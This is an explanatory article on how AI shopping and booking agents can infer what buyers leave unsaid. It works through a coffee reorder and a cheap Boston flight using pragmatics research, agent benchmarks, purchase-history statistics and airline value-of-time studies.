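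In the first round both players saw three flights, and the customer described the best one. In each later round they saw three new flights, and the assistant either guessed or asked for another description. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong guess lost 100 and asking lost 20, so customers had a reason to say things that would also help in later rounds. The 813 games produced 2,568 utterances. Some customers only identified the flight ("i like the flight that is $64"), while others tried to list everything they liked and disliked.

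In the test, each model used a customer's utterances to pick that customer's best flight from new sets of three, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. The full model (α = 0.5) was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a version that used only the chosen flights (α = 1) and 57.8% for one that used only the descriptions (α = 0). For comparison, a model given the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the others would score 60.2%.

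Most of the full model's advantage therefore came from the descriptions, and also using the chosen flights added only 1.3 points. The choices became more informative relative to the descriptions as a game went on. Customers tended to repeat the features they felt most strongly about, so their later descriptions added less new information, while each new choice gave some evidence about all eight features.

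Reasoning about the speaker helped. Two versions that inferred preferences directly from the words, without calculating how likely a speaker was to choose these words over others, scored 53.6% and 52.7%. The model would have reached 62.9% if someone had told it in each round whether to rely on the flight or on the description, so it could still improve at telling the two kinds of utterance apart. Lin and colleagues give "i like the cheap jetblue flight" as a hard case, since the customer may like JetBlue in general or may just be identifying a flight.

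The experiment differs from real shopping. The game drew the weights at random, so a customer was as likely to enjoy long stopovers as to hate them, and the model started from a uniform prior. A real agent can do better by starting from the knowledge that most people prefer cheap flights and short journeys, which Lin and colleagues suggest as a next step. They also used BERT, a small language model even by 2022 standards. The part of the system that matched an utterance to one of three flights was right only 74% of the time, and a current model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

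In other respects the game was easier than shopping. The test set consisted of the 91 highest-scoring games, in which customer and assistant had understood each other best. Customers could see the available flights. They also had their own preferences in front of them as a list of numbers, so they couldn't overlook a feature that mattered.

### What silence about a feature means

Buyers leave most features of a purchase unmentioned, and they do so for different reasons. They may be indifferent to a feature, as most travellers are to the model of the aircraft, in which case the agent should ignore it. They may assume a default, such as economy class, and the agent should apply it. Or they may never have thought about the feature, as with the fourteen-hour journey, and the agent should protect them from something they have no view on yet.

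Under Grice's maxims, a buyer who doesn't care about a feature and one who assumes a default would both leave it unmentioned, because mentioning it would give more information than needed. The maxims don't help when the buyer never thought of the feature. The agent could draw an inference from "cheap" because the buyer chose that word over "cheapest". A buyer who never considered connections didn't choose to leave out "nonstop", so the agent can't use the same reasoning.

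Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, tried the simplest interpretation, that an unmentioned feature is irrelevant. They asked people which of two items they preferred and which features mattered. They then created further comparisons by swapping the features each person didn't mention, and assumed that the preference stayed the same.

Suppose a buyer compares B, the $189 nonstop, with a $240 flight that has one connection, and chooses B "because it's cheaper". The buyer didn't mention connections, so the method swaps the number of connections between the two flights and predicts that the buyer would also choose a $189 flight with one connection over a $240 nonstop. That may well be false, because B was both cheaper and nonstop, so the buyer needed to give only one reason for choosing it.

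Peng and colleagues distinguish a general and a cautious version of this inference. In the general version, the feature is irrelevant whatever its value, so this buyer would accept three connections as readily as one. In the cautious version, which they used, the feature is irrelevant only for the values being compared. This limits the errors, but the flight example shows that the inference can still be wrong.

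The researchers tested the method on 20 sets of preferences from FlightPref, using GPT-4 to list the features that mattered from the customers' descriptions. It learned the preferences from fewer comparisons than a standard method that used only the choices. In a second task, with imaginary mushrooms that differed in six features, the advantage was largest when only one feature affected the mushroom's value. This makes sense, because an unmentioned feature is usually irrelevant when few features matter. However, people in both tasks knew exactly what they were supposed to want, and in the mushroom task the researchers asked them which features were important, a question that a buyer typing a six-word request has not answered.

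Even when people are asked for their objectives, they leave many out. In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked people to list their objectives for important decisions and later had them pick out the objectives that were relevant. Across three studies, participants had omitted nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant, and they rated the omitted objectives as almost as important as the ones they had listed. In a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond and colleagues identified two causes. People don't consider a broad enough range of objectives, and they don't think deeply enough to name each one within the range they do consider.

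These findings allow a rough estimate of how much an agent can infer from what a request doesn't mention. Suppose that 80% of travellers would object to two connections, and that those who don't care never mention them. If a request doesn't mention connections, the agent should lower its 80% estimate by an amount that depends on how often travellers who do care would fail to mention them.

| Chance that a buyer who cares leaves it out | Probability that the buyer cares, given silence |
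|---|---|
| 10% (a long, detailed instruction) | 29% |
| 50% (roughly the rate Bond and colleagues found) | 67% |
| 90% (a one-line instruction) | 78% |

The 10% and 90% are guesses, and the 50% comes from more important decisions than buying a ticket, but the direction is clear. If a buyer has specified the airline, seat, departure time and bags but hasn't mentioned connections, the agent can reasonably infer that connections matter little to them. The request "book me a cheap flight to Boston" gives almost no evidence about connections, so the agent should keep its existing assumptions about travellers in general.

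### Does the buyer choose words with care?

The inference from "cheap" to flight B assumes that the buyer knows roughly what is for sale and chooses words accordingly, but neither is certain. Like the designer in inverse reward design who never imagined lava, a buyer who has never heard of fourteen-hour itineraries has no reason to distinguish "cheap" from "cheapest". Many people also type the first word that comes to mind.

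Suppose that half of all buyers choose between "cheap" and "cheapest" as the Rational Speech Acts model predicts, while the other half type "cheap" regardless of what they want. The posterior probability of B then falls from 75% to 60%. An agent that assumes every buyer chooses their words carefully will be overconfident about the half who don't.

It could also err in the other direction, by treating a carefully chosen word as a careless one. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared the two errors. They considered a robot that learns a person's goal by watching them act. A "literal" person simply pursues the goal, while a "pedagogic" one acts so as to teach the robot what the goal is. The robot can assume either kind of person, which gives four combinations, and Milli and Dragan proved that their payoffs always rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

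1. pedagogic person, robot that assumes a pedagogic person
2. pedagogic person, robot that assumes a literal person
3. literal person, robot that assumes a literal person
4. literal person, robot that assumes a pedagogic person

The proof needs only two assumptions. Each robot responds in the best possible way to the kind of person it assumes, which puts the first combination above the second and the third above the fourth. The pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal-minded robot as the literal person does, which puts the second above the third. It is therefore worse for a robot to treat a literal person as pedagogic than to treat a pedagogic person as literal.

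Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Some of them knew that a learner would watch. The robot that interpreted people's moves as teaching did no better than the robot that didn't, even with people who were trying to teach. One reason may be that people teach inconsistently, since the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the teaching group.

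These were movements on a grid, so the result may not carry over fully to language. It still suggests that an agent should not infer much from whether a buyer it doesn't know says "cheap" or "cheapest". It does not support buying the fourteen-hour flight, because Milli and Dragan's literal robot still uses the evidence to infer what the person wants, whereas an agent that simply optimises the literal request does not.

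### How well current language models do it

Most agents rely on what a large language model has learned about how people talk, rather than running an explicit calculation like the one in Lin and colleagues' model. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reviews earlier work in which further training, step-by-step reasoning and worked examples improved how well models understood implied meaning. It argues that prompts based on pragmatic theories also help.

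In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on such inferences and can stop making them when a speaker proves unreliable. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 followed instructions for building with coloured blocks. For example, a model might be told to stack three blue blocks and then to "stack two blocks" beside them. The natural inference is that those two are also blue, much as "order more coffee" suggests the usual brand.

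One speaker, Pia, left out a colour or number only when this inference was correct. The models made the inference in 98% (GPT), 92.4% (Claude) and 88.8% (Gemini) of her incomplete instructions, without any examples to learn from. The other speaker, Lisa, left out just as much, but the inference was wrong for eight of her twelve incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the models saw what the speaker had wanted, so they could learn how the two speakers differed.

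In a second experiment, builders gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. Making the natural inference therefore gains 10 points with Pia but loses 3.3 on average with Lisa, while asking gains a net 5 with either. A builder who knows the speakers does best by always asking Lisa and never asking Pia.

| Model | Questions to Pia (12 incomplete instructions) | Questions to Lisa (12 incomplete instructions) | Correct structures overall |
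|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to this policy. GPT-5.1 almost never asked, even though it had reported clearly lower confidence with Lisa than with Pia in the first experiment. Gemini asked both speakers nearly every time. Human participants who asked questions did so in 37.1% of Lisa's trials and 27.5% of Pia's, although they got no answers. The models had detected that Lisa was harder to follow, but at the end they wrongly attributed this to her leaving out more information than Pia.

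This means a capable shopping agent will probably draw the ordinary inferences from a buyer's wording but may not learn that a particular buyer's wording is a poor guide to what they want. But blocks are simpler than purchases, and all three models date from 2025.

In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Grice's maxims to classify faulty instructions. Missing details violate Quantity, for example, and ambiguous wording violates Manner. They rewrote working instructions to contain such faults and gave them to agents running on seven models. When the agents could not ask questions, missing or altered details cut their scores by an average of 50% on operating-system and database tasks and 20% on tasks that used online services, which are closer to shopping. Ambiguous wording cut them by 46% and 13%. As in AM-Bench, some of the deleted details were impossible to guess.

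*Beyond expert users* (2026), a shopping test, avoids that problem by letting agents talk to simulated buyers. The five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found suitable products when they received the buyer's full preferences at the start. All five did worse when they had to learn those preferences through conversation, including with simulated buyers who formed some of their preferences only as they talked.

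## Inferring constraints from past purchases and bookings

The word "more" in "order more coffee" refers to coffee the buyer has had before, which the agent can look up. Of the twelve past orders in the coffee example, nine were for brand X at $11 to $13, two were for brand Y during stock-outs, and one was a gift of capsules. Brand X now costs $24.

### Counting the coffee orders

The agent first has to find the relevant orders. A search of the account for "coffee" may also return paper filters and a coffee table, and miss a bag listed as "House Blend, whole bean".

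The simplest estimate of what the buyer wants is each product's share of the orders, which for X is 9/12, or 75%. Shares behave badly when there are few orders, because after a single purchase one product would get 100% and every other product zero. A common correction is to add an imaginary order, called a *pseudo-count*, to each product before dividing. With one pseudo-count for each of the three products, the estimate for X is

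P(X) = (9 + 1) / (12 + 3) = 10/15 ≈ 0.67

Brand Y gets a probability of 0.20 and the capsules 0.13. The pseudo-counts act as a prior, so an agent with no past orders would give each product a probability of one third.

The agent then removes the orders that don't reflect the buyer's own taste. The buyer ordered Y only because X was unavailable, and someone else drank the capsules. That leaves nine orders, all for X:

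P(X) = (9 + 1) / (9 + 3) = 10/12 ≈ 0.83

The agent has no new orders for X. It is more confident only because it decided that the other three orders weren't evidence against X, so the estimate depends on that decision being right. It also depends on the size of the pseudo-count. With two imaginary orders for each product it would be 0.73, and with half an order each it would be 0.90.

However, deleting the three orders leaves Y and the capsules tied at 0.08. If X sold out again, the agent would have no reason to prefer Y, a coffee the buyer has twice accepted, to capsules that may not fit any machine in the house. It would do better to keep the two Y orders as evidence of what the buyer chooses when X is unavailable, which gives Y a score of (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 0.75, in that situation. The agent can record the capsules in a separate list of presents, where they might be useful next December.

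Sorting the orders like this requires information the agent may not have. The agent can often identify a gift by its separate delivery address or attached message. But an order history usually lists what the buyer bought but not what was out of stock that day, so an agent might see two unexplained orders for Y and conclude that the buyer likes an occasional change.

The last step is to check whether the current situation resembles the past, which is much harder for price than for quantity. For quantity, the agent can use the dates of past orders. If the buyer orders one bag a month and last ordered five weeks ago, the agent can reasonably order one bag. If the last order was four days ago, something has probably changed, and the usual quantity is a weaker guess.

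### A price the buyer has never paid

The figure of 0.83 applies to days when X costs about $12. The agent has never seen the buyer face a price of $24.

Let *m* be the most this buyer would pay for a bag of X. Each purchase shows that *m* is at least the price paid, so the nine orders together establish that *m* is at least $13. If *m* hasn't changed over time, the single most expensive order establishes this alone, and the other eight add nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the buyer would pay $24 is

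P(*m* ≥ 24 | *m* ≥ 13) = P(*m* ≥ 24) / P(*m* ≥ 13)

Both probabilities on the right come from the agent's prior about coffee buyers. If it estimates that 50% of them would pay $13 for a bag like this and 10% would pay $24, the answer is 20%. If it estimates that 80% would pay $13 and 40% would pay $24, the answer is 50%, even though the buyer's history is the same.

Refusals would be more informative than further purchases. If X had cost $16 one week in March and the buyer had looked at it and left without buying, the agent could infer that the buyer's price limit was below $16, at least for that week. An agent that sees only completed orders has no record of such visits.

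The nine orders fit two patterns. The buyer always chose brand X if it was available, and never paid more than $13. While X cost about $12, every order fit both patterns, so the orders couldn't show which one the buyer cared about. The robot in inverse reward design lacked evidence about lava for the same reason. If X costs $24 today and Y costs $12, the agent can follow the brand pattern by buying X or the price pattern by buying Y, but not both.

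| Action | What the agent assumes | Support in the past orders |
|---|---|---|
| Buy X at $24 | The buyer would pay $12 more for X than for Y | None, because the buyer has never had to pay extra for X |
| Buy Y at $12 | The buyer would rather switch than pay double | Two orders, both when X was unavailable |
| Buy a half-size bag of X for about $13 | The buyer cares about the total and can manage with less coffee | None on quantity, though the total stays within the usual range |
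| Ask | The answer is worth the interruption and will come before the coffee runs out | None |

Nine choices of X over Y at similar prices show that the buyer prefers X, but not by how much. An agent that buys X at $24 has therefore mistaken a consistent preference for a strong one. The case for buying Y is only a little better, because the buyer has accepted Y before, but only when X was unavailable. If the buyer had set a spending limit earlier, it would rule out some of these actions, but it wouldn't show which of the others the buyer wants.

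Grocery delivery services face a similar choice when an item runs out, and many let customers pick a replacement in advance or refuse substitutes. An agent could store such a rule for coffee, but it would need to record the condition as well as the product, because "Y if X is sold out" doesn't cover a day when X is in stock at twice its usual price.

### What a purchase reveals

Economists infer what people want from what they choose, a method they call *revealed preference*. If a buyer chose X when Y was also available and affordable, the buyer presumably likes X at least as much as Y at those prices. Purchases are often better evidence of people's tastes than what people say when asked, because buyers spend their own money. But the inference depends on the buyer having known about both options, paid for the purchase and bought it for their own use.

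The first of these conditions often fails in online shops, because the shop decides what a buyer sees. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test that treats real purchases as the right answers, warns that those purchases also depend on what the platform ranked highly and what was in stock. Nine orders for X look the same in a buyer's account whether the buyer compared a dozen coffees and settled on X, or clicked the first result once and then pressed "buy again" eight times.

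Purchases for other people can cause an agent to misjudge who the user is, as well as what to order. In *Large Language Models Empowered Personalized Web Agents*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) used a language model to infer Amazon customers' gender, age and occupation from their purchases. If a family shares an account, the same method could produce a profile that describes none of its members.

Travel bookings mix purposes as well. Suppose the buyer of the Boston flight has made ten earlier trips. Seven were nonstop work trips paid for by the employer, and three were holidays on cheaper flights with a connection. With one pseudo-count for nonstop flights and one for flights with a connection, the pooled history gives a probability of 8/12, or 0.67, that the buyer wants a nonstop. The estimate should be 8/9, or 0.89, if the Boston trip is for work and 1/5, or 0.20, if it is a holiday. The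 pooled estimate is too low for work trips and too high for holidays, so an agent that uses it will book holiday flights that are too expensive. The words "on Friday" and "cheap" in the instruction hint at a weekend away, and a human travel agent would probably ask whether it is one. The work bookings are also poor evidence of what the buyer would pay for, since the employer paid for them.

A buyer's needs can also change. Suppose a buyer has ordered regular coffee eight times and then, on a doctor's advice, decaffeinated twice. Decaffeinated makes up 20% of the orders if they all count equally. An agent could instead give each order half the weight of the one after it, which raises decaffeinated's share to 75%. But if the buyer had chosen decaffeinated only because regular was out of stock both times, the same weights would wrongly suggest a change of taste. *Orion* (Hu, Ge and colleagues,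 2026) describes current web agents as weak at tracking such changes and proposes an agent that balances long-term preferences against those of the particular situation.

Even a freely chosen, well-informed purchase shows only what the buyer expected to like. Ratings, returns and complaints show whether they did. In *AgenticShop*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini two products that the same Amazon customer had bought, one rated high and one rated low, and asked it which suited the customer better. It was right 54% of the time when it saw only a shopping query, barely better than chance. Its accuracy was 70% with the customer's purchase history, 78% with a written summary of the customer's tastes, and 81% with a checklist of specific requirements, such as preferred brands and sensitivity to price. A model had written the summary and the checklist from the customer's past purchases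 and reviews, so some of their advantage may come from the customer's reviews of the two products being compared.

### When the agent's own choices enter the history

Once an agent starts buying things, the account's history includes its orders as well as the buyer's. Suppose a buyer with no history asks for coffee, and the agent picks one of three brands at random. The buyer doesn't complain. The agent counts the order as a preference and buys the same brand again each month. After nine months, its estimate for that brand is (9 + 1) / (9 + 3), or 0.83. Although this buyer never chose a brand, the agent is as confident as it was about brand X after nine orders that the buyer had chosen.

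The lack of complaints is some evidence that the buyer finds the coffee acceptable. Suppose the agent starts out 50% sure of this, and that a buyer who disliked the coffee would complain about any given order 20% of the time. Nine orders without a complaint would then raise the 50% to about 88%. That calculation generously assumes that the nine silences are independent. If 20% of dissatisfied buyers complain about the first bag and the rest never complain, nine silences are no more informative than one, and the agent should be only 56% sure. In either case, the agent has learned that the coffee is probably acceptable, not that the buyer prefers it to the other two.

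The same loop can overwrite real preferences. If the agent substitutes Y for ten months because X costs $24, a plain count of the cleaned history gives X 10/22 and Y 11/22, which makes Y look like the favourite. An agent that relies on this count will keep buying Y even if the price of X falls back to $12.

An agent can avoid most of this by recording who chose each item and giving little or no weight to its own unconfirmed guesses. Orders the buyer approved after seeing alternatives deserve more weight, as do corrections such as "not that one again". Shops create a weaker version of the same problem when they rank products by past sales, and the agent can't fix that from inside one account.

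### How much a history improves an agent's choices

Several research groups have compared agents with and without access to a user's history. In an early study, Cai and colleagues used purchases and reviews from 1,000 Amazon customers. A language model wrote shopping requests for products the customers had bought and liked, and the agent's score depended on how high that product ranked in its search results.

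In later tests, the requests left out more of what the user wanted. *Persona2Web* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) generated a year of web activity for each of 50 invented people, with cancellations and changes in about 10% of the records. It then gave agents requests such as finding a doctor "in my usual area" on "my preferred website". *PersonaTrail* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) had an AI agent browse live websites as 200 invented users, so the histories contained real clicks and page visits. Some of its 2,524 requests depend on a habit ("Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy"), and others on a single past event, such as the user viewing a recipe last Tuesday.

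The APeB test is the closest to actual shopping. It contains 5,648 sessions in which a real person searched, looked at many products and bought one within 30 minutes. The model is given either the person's first relevant search, which is often vague ("campus ootd", short for "outfit of the day"), or their last, which is more precise ("oversized long-sleeve"). It then has to pick which of about 14 products the person viewed was the one they bought. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

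| Test | Model | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, product search (score from 0 to 1) | GPT-4o | 0.647 | 0.622 |
| *Persona2Web*, tasks completed | best result | 0% | 13% |
| *PersonaTrail*, habits, one website | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 62.7% |
| *APeB*, vague search | GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 25.6% |
| *APeB*, precise search | GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 37.4% |

The gain ranges from negative to more than 60 points, largely because the requests differ in how much they leave out. Cai and colleagues' search requests often described the product's brand and features, so a purchase history provided little extra information and could distract the model. GPT-4o always called the search function when it had no history, but called the wrong function in 7% of search tasks when it received relevant past purchases. These errors are enough to explain its lower score with a history.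 An agent that Cai and colleagues trained to use purchase records scored 0.652, slightly higher than GPT-4o without a history.

In Persona2Web and PersonaTrail, by contrast, the request explicitly refers to something only the history contains. An agent that can't see the history has almost no chance, so the large gains measure how well it can look up a preference after the user has pointed to it. "Order more coffee" resembles these requests, but "Book me a cheap flight to Boston on Friday" doesn't refer to earlier flights, so the agent would have to realise that they might matter.

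How the agent stores the history also greatly affects how many tasks it completes. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 62.7% of PersonaTrail's one-website habit tasks with a memory that kept separate notes on past events and recurring preferences, compared with 32.3% with a memory designed to save reusable steps for operating websites. With the better memory, the other five models completed between 21.6% (Llama 4 Scout) and 60.0% (Gemini 3 Flash). When requests involved two or three websites, no model completed more than 27%.

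Agents without the user's history often still reached a page that met the general request. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 79.8% of the one-website tasks, but it applied the user's preference in only 7.7%. For example, it might choose a book in the wrong genre.

### Finding the preference in the records

The coffee calculation began with twelve relevant orders, already sorted by product. PersonaTrail shows how much harder the task is without that preparation. It tested a majority vote, which took the most frequent item in each user's browsing history as their preference. This was right for 6.9% of the one-website requests, because the most frequent clicks were on cookie banners, menus and search buttons. Accuracy rose to 41.4% when the method was given the relevant browsing sessions, and to 86.0% when it was also given the type of preference, such as "genre". A language model working from the full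 history without this help reached 61.9%.

Counting is therefore the easy part, and it gives good answers once someone has decided which records matter and what to count in them. PersonaTrail's users were also simpler than real ones. Each had one fixed preference of each kind, so an agent never had to handle a change of taste or a favourite brand that had become too expensive.

*AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance agents lose at each stage. The study defined ten users with twelve preferences each, such as driving rather than cycling, or adding products to a wishlist rather than the cart. An AI agent acted out each preference once on a simulated shop, discussion forum or map site. The study then tested six models on 480 new tasks that depended on these preferences without stating them, and varied how much information the models received about the user.

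| What the agent received | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 7.7% | 7.9% |
| Sessions from a user with opposite tastes | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| A preference inferred from two retrieved sessions | 15.6% | 11.7% |
| A profile that GPT-5 rebuilt from all the user's sessions | 17.7% | 14.2% |
| The user's true profile, with all twelve preferences | 68.3% | 41.9% |
| Only the preference the task required | 82.9% | 62.9% |

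Since the wrong user's sessions gave no benefit, the improvement from the right user's sessions must come from information about that user. But the improvement is small compared with the 50 points or more that Gemini 3 Pro gained from a correct profile. The rebuilt profiles covered only about 52% of the true preferences on average. Even that figure is inflated, because GPT-5 could read the reasoning of the agent that had acted out the preferences, and that agent had received them in writing.

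The agents usually found the right session but then misinterpreted it. A search retrieved the relevant session in 71.9% of tasks, but the agents followed the user's preference in only 22.5% to 29.8%. In one common error, the user had filtered a list of products and the agent concluded that the user liked to sort it. Two people who looked at 60 of the sessions identified the preference 86% of the time, so the sessions usually contained enough information to infer it.

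Tasks that depended on two preferences were much harder than tasks that depended on one. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate fell from 22.9% to 8.3%, and GPT-5.4's from 20.4% to 5.0%. Purchases commonly involve at least two preferences, such as brand and price in the coffee order.

Agents had trouble with price even when they didn't have to infer anything from raw records. In AgenticShop, eight systems, including ChatGPT Search and the browsing agent Browser Use, received a written account of a customer's tastes and looked for suitable products on the open web. The best system met about 38% of the items on the customer's checklist. Of the recommendations that failed on price, about 70% were over budget. AgenticShop suggests this is because online prices vary between versions of a product and the systems struggle to add up shipping, taxes and discounts. For the coffee buyer, an agent that reads only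 the listed price could choose a $12 bag with $6 of shipping and mistakenly treat it as within the usual range. AgenticShop didn't test the systems without the written account, so it doesn't show how much the customer's history contributed.

Some failures in these tests have little to do with preferences. Gemini 3 Pro finished fewer than half of the AdaptArena tasks in which it had acted on the right preference, often because it repeated the same steps or didn't stop at the right moment. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2026. Later models are probably better at operating websites, which would raise their scores even if they were no better at interpreting a user's history.

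Results from real shoppers in APeB suggest that their histories contain more useful information than language models currently extract. UniSAR, a conventional product-search model that the researchers trained on past orders, picked the right product for vague searches 14.1% of the time without a history and 25.9% with one, a gain of almost 12 points. GPT-5.2 reached about the same accuracy with a history, but gained less than 2 points from it. Its accuracy came mainly from understanding the words of the search, so a system that combined this ability with UniSAR's use of histories might do better than either model.

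Without any history, GPT-5.2 chose correctly on APeB 23.8% of the time from the shopper's first search and 33.4% from the last. The fuller wording added 9.6 points, about five times as much as history added to the vague first search. Part of that gain comes from shoppers looking at products between the first and last searches and learning what to ask for. The sessions also exclude quick repeat purchases, since every shopper searched at least twice and looked at ten or more items before buying. Past orders should help considerably more with a monthly bag of coffee than with an outfit the buyer has never bought before.

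## Filling gaps when nothing is known about the buyer

If a new buyer's first instruction is "book me a cheap flight to Boston on Friday", the agent has no past orders to consult and has to start from what travellers in general want. Transport economists have studied this for decades, because airlines need to predict which flights people will take and governments need to know what a shorter journey is worth.

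### What an hour of travel time is worth

Economists usually give each flight a score that falls with its fare and its length, and assume that travellers tend to choose flights with higher scores:

score = −*a* × fare − *b* × hours

P(choose flight *i*) = exp(score of *i*) / sum of exp(score) over all the flights

This is a *logit model*. The probabilities allow for tastes and mistakes that the researcher can't see. For example, if *a* is 0.02 per dollar and *b* is 0.70 per hour, the model predicts that about 85% of travellers would choose the $189 nonstop (B), 14% would choose C, 1% would choose D, and 0.1% would choose the fourteen-hour flight (A). Researchers estimate *a* and *b* by finding the values that make people's actual choices most likely. The ratio *b*/*a* is the value of an hour, here $35.

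Landau, Gosling and colleagues (2015) estimated such a model in *Measuring Air Carrier Passengers Values of Time by Trip Component*, using a survey in which 1,171 air travellers chose between hypothetical trips.

| Traveller's annual income | Value of an hour of flight time, business | Value of an hour of flight time, leisure |
|---|---|---|
| All incomes | $51.01 | $34.91 |
| Under $75,000 | $33.66 | $30.05 |
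| $75,000 to $199,999 | $58.91 | $41.18 |
| $200,000 or more | $100.99 | $95.43 |

Income matters more than the purpose of the trip. Landau and colleagues cite other estimates of similar size. An earlier survey valued business travellers' time at about $70 an hour and everyone else's at half that, and the US Department of Transportation recommended $60.00 and $32.60 respectively.

Survey answers are hypothetical, and people may spend imaginary money more freely. Records of real ticket sales avoid that problem, but airlines charge more for flights that are in demand, so travellers seem to choose expensive flights willingly. The model then underestimates how much they dislike paying (*a*), and the ratio *b*/*a* comes out too high. *Accounting for Price Endogeneity in Airline Itinerary Choice Models* (Lurkin, Garrow and colleagues, 2016) found this bias in a database of more than three million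 tickets for US flights in May 2013. The paper corrected for it by predicting each fare partly from the airline's other fares and its seat capacity, then giving the unexplained part of the fare its own term in the choice model. Surveys avoid this bias because the researcher sets the fares.

### Scoring the four Boston flights

Landau and colleagues estimated that leisure travellers would pay $123.30, and business travellers $286.32, to avoid an hour of *expected delay*, which is the chance of a delay multiplied by its average length. They did not estimate a price for a connection, but these figures can be used to approximate one. If each connection adds a 10% chance of arriving three hours late, it adds 0.3 hours of expected delay. That costs a leisure traveller about $37 and a business traveller about $86, on top of the cost of the hours the connection adds to the schedule.

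| Option | Fare | Hours | Connections | Total cost, leisure | Total cost, business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $129 | 14 | two | $692 | $1,015 |
| B | $189 | 2.5 | none | $276 | $317 |
| C | $176 | 5.5 | one | $405 | $542 |
| D | $412 | 2.5 | none | $499 | $540 |

B is the best flight for both groups and A is the worst. Only C and D change places, with D ranking higher for business travellers, and the $2 or $3 difference between them depends entirely on the guess of 10%. The table also leaves out D's refund terms, which would matter more to someone whose meetings get rescheduled.

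These figures strongly support B as the default. Even ignoring connections, A beats B only for a buyer who values an hour at less than the $5.22 break-even, about 15% of the leisure average. A buyer who types "cheap" probably values time less than the average traveller does, but B would still win if that value were four-fifths below the average. The weak point is multiplying one hourly value by all the extra hours. The survey didn't specifically cover a fourteen-hour trip to a city two and a half hours away, and buyers may not value the eleventh extra hour the same as the first.

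An inconvenient departure time could change the result. Economists call the gap between when someone wants to leave and when the flight leaves *schedule delay*, and *Analysing air transport connectivity in Africa through airline decisions* (2025) reviews research in which both business and leisure travellers were willing to pay to avoid it. If B left at five in the morning and C at ten, C would be the better flight for a leisure traveller who would pay more than $129 to leave five hours later, or a business traveller who would pay more than $226. Lurkin and colleagues used 1,260 separate terms to let the appeal of each departure time vary with the day of the week, the distance and the direction of travel, among other things. A single rule such as "nobody likes early flights" is therefore unlikely to be enough for an agent.

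### What the situation adds

An agent that knows nothing about the buyer's tastes may still know something about the trip. If the buyer has given it access to a calendar that shows a noon meeting in Boston on Friday, the agent should rule out any flight that lands after noon, whatever the price. The meeting also suggests a business trip, where an hour of expected delay costs more than twice as much as on a leisure trip, so the agent should leave more time between landing and the meeting than it would before a lunch with friends.

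With a child on the booking, flight A saves $120 instead of $60. Landau and colleagues think it unlikely that children value time as their parents do, and if the child's time counts for nothing, the break-even value of the adult's time doubles to $10.43 an hour. That favours A slightly. But a fourteen-hour journey with two changes of plane is harder for an adult looking after a four-year-old than for one who can read a book.

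The buyer's home address suggests which of Chicago's two main airports they would normally use. Landau and colleagues found that leisure travellers would pay $16.95 to save an hour getting to the airport, about half what they would pay to save an hour of flight time, so a $15 saving wouldn't justify an extra hour's travel to the other airport. They caution that the two estimates come from separate sets of questions. Five dollars may feel like much more on a $20 taxi ride than on a $600 fare.

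Even the time of booking is a clue about the buyer. *Price Discrimination in International Airline Markets* (2021) models each nonstop passenger as a business or leisure traveller, with a probability that changes as departure approaches. Requests made on Thursday night for a Friday flight presumably come from a different mix of people than requests made in March for a Friday in June.

### When no traveller is average

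Dividing travellers by sensitivity to time and price may be more useful than dividing them into business and leisure. *The Importance of Direct Routes for Air Travel Itinerary Choices* inferred groups from travellers' choices and found one sensitive to time and another sensitive to price. Both would pay extra for a direct flight, the time-sensitive group substantially more. The reason for the trip helped predict a traveller's group, as did whether an employer was paying and how much experience the traveller had with layovers. Even among business passengers who looked identical in the data, Warburg, Bhat and Adler (2006) found large differences in willingness to pay.

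The average of buyers' preferences can therefore suit no one. Suppose half the people flying to Boston on Friday want to leave at 7 a.m. and half at 7 p.m. The average preferred departure is 1 p.m., six hours from the time anyone wants. Suppose each hour away from the preferred time costs a traveller $10, up to a maximum of $30, because by then the day is spoilt. A 1 p.m. flight costs everyone $30. A 7 a.m. flight costs half of them nothing and the other half $30, for an average of $15.

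An agent should score each flight for each group and then average the scores, rather than averaging the groups' tastes first. The order doesn't matter for the value of an hour, because total cost rises linearly with that value. It matters a great deal when people prefer a point in the middle of a range, as with departure time, the strength of coffee or the firmness of a mattress.

### The best average or the fewest rejections

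An agent could pick the option with the highest average score or the one that the fewest buyers would send back. Both rules probably lead to B for the Boston flight, but they can lead to different choices for coffee.

Suppose a new buyer types "order some coffee" and the shop sells whole beans and ground coffee. Of every 100 buyers, 60 own a grinder and would each gain $10 from the beans, while the other 40 have no use for them and would each lose $8. With ground coffee, 90 buyers would each gain $3, and the other 10 would each lose $5 because they own only capsule machines.

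| | Average benefit | Buyers who would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole beans | $2.80 | 40 of 100 |
| Ground coffee | $2.20 | 10 of 100 |

Beans score better on average, but four in ten buyers get something they can't use. If the time and annoyance of sending the order back add more than $2 to a buyer's loss, ground coffee scores better on average. Minimising rejections is appealing largely because it allows for this time and annoyance, which a simple score tends to leave out.

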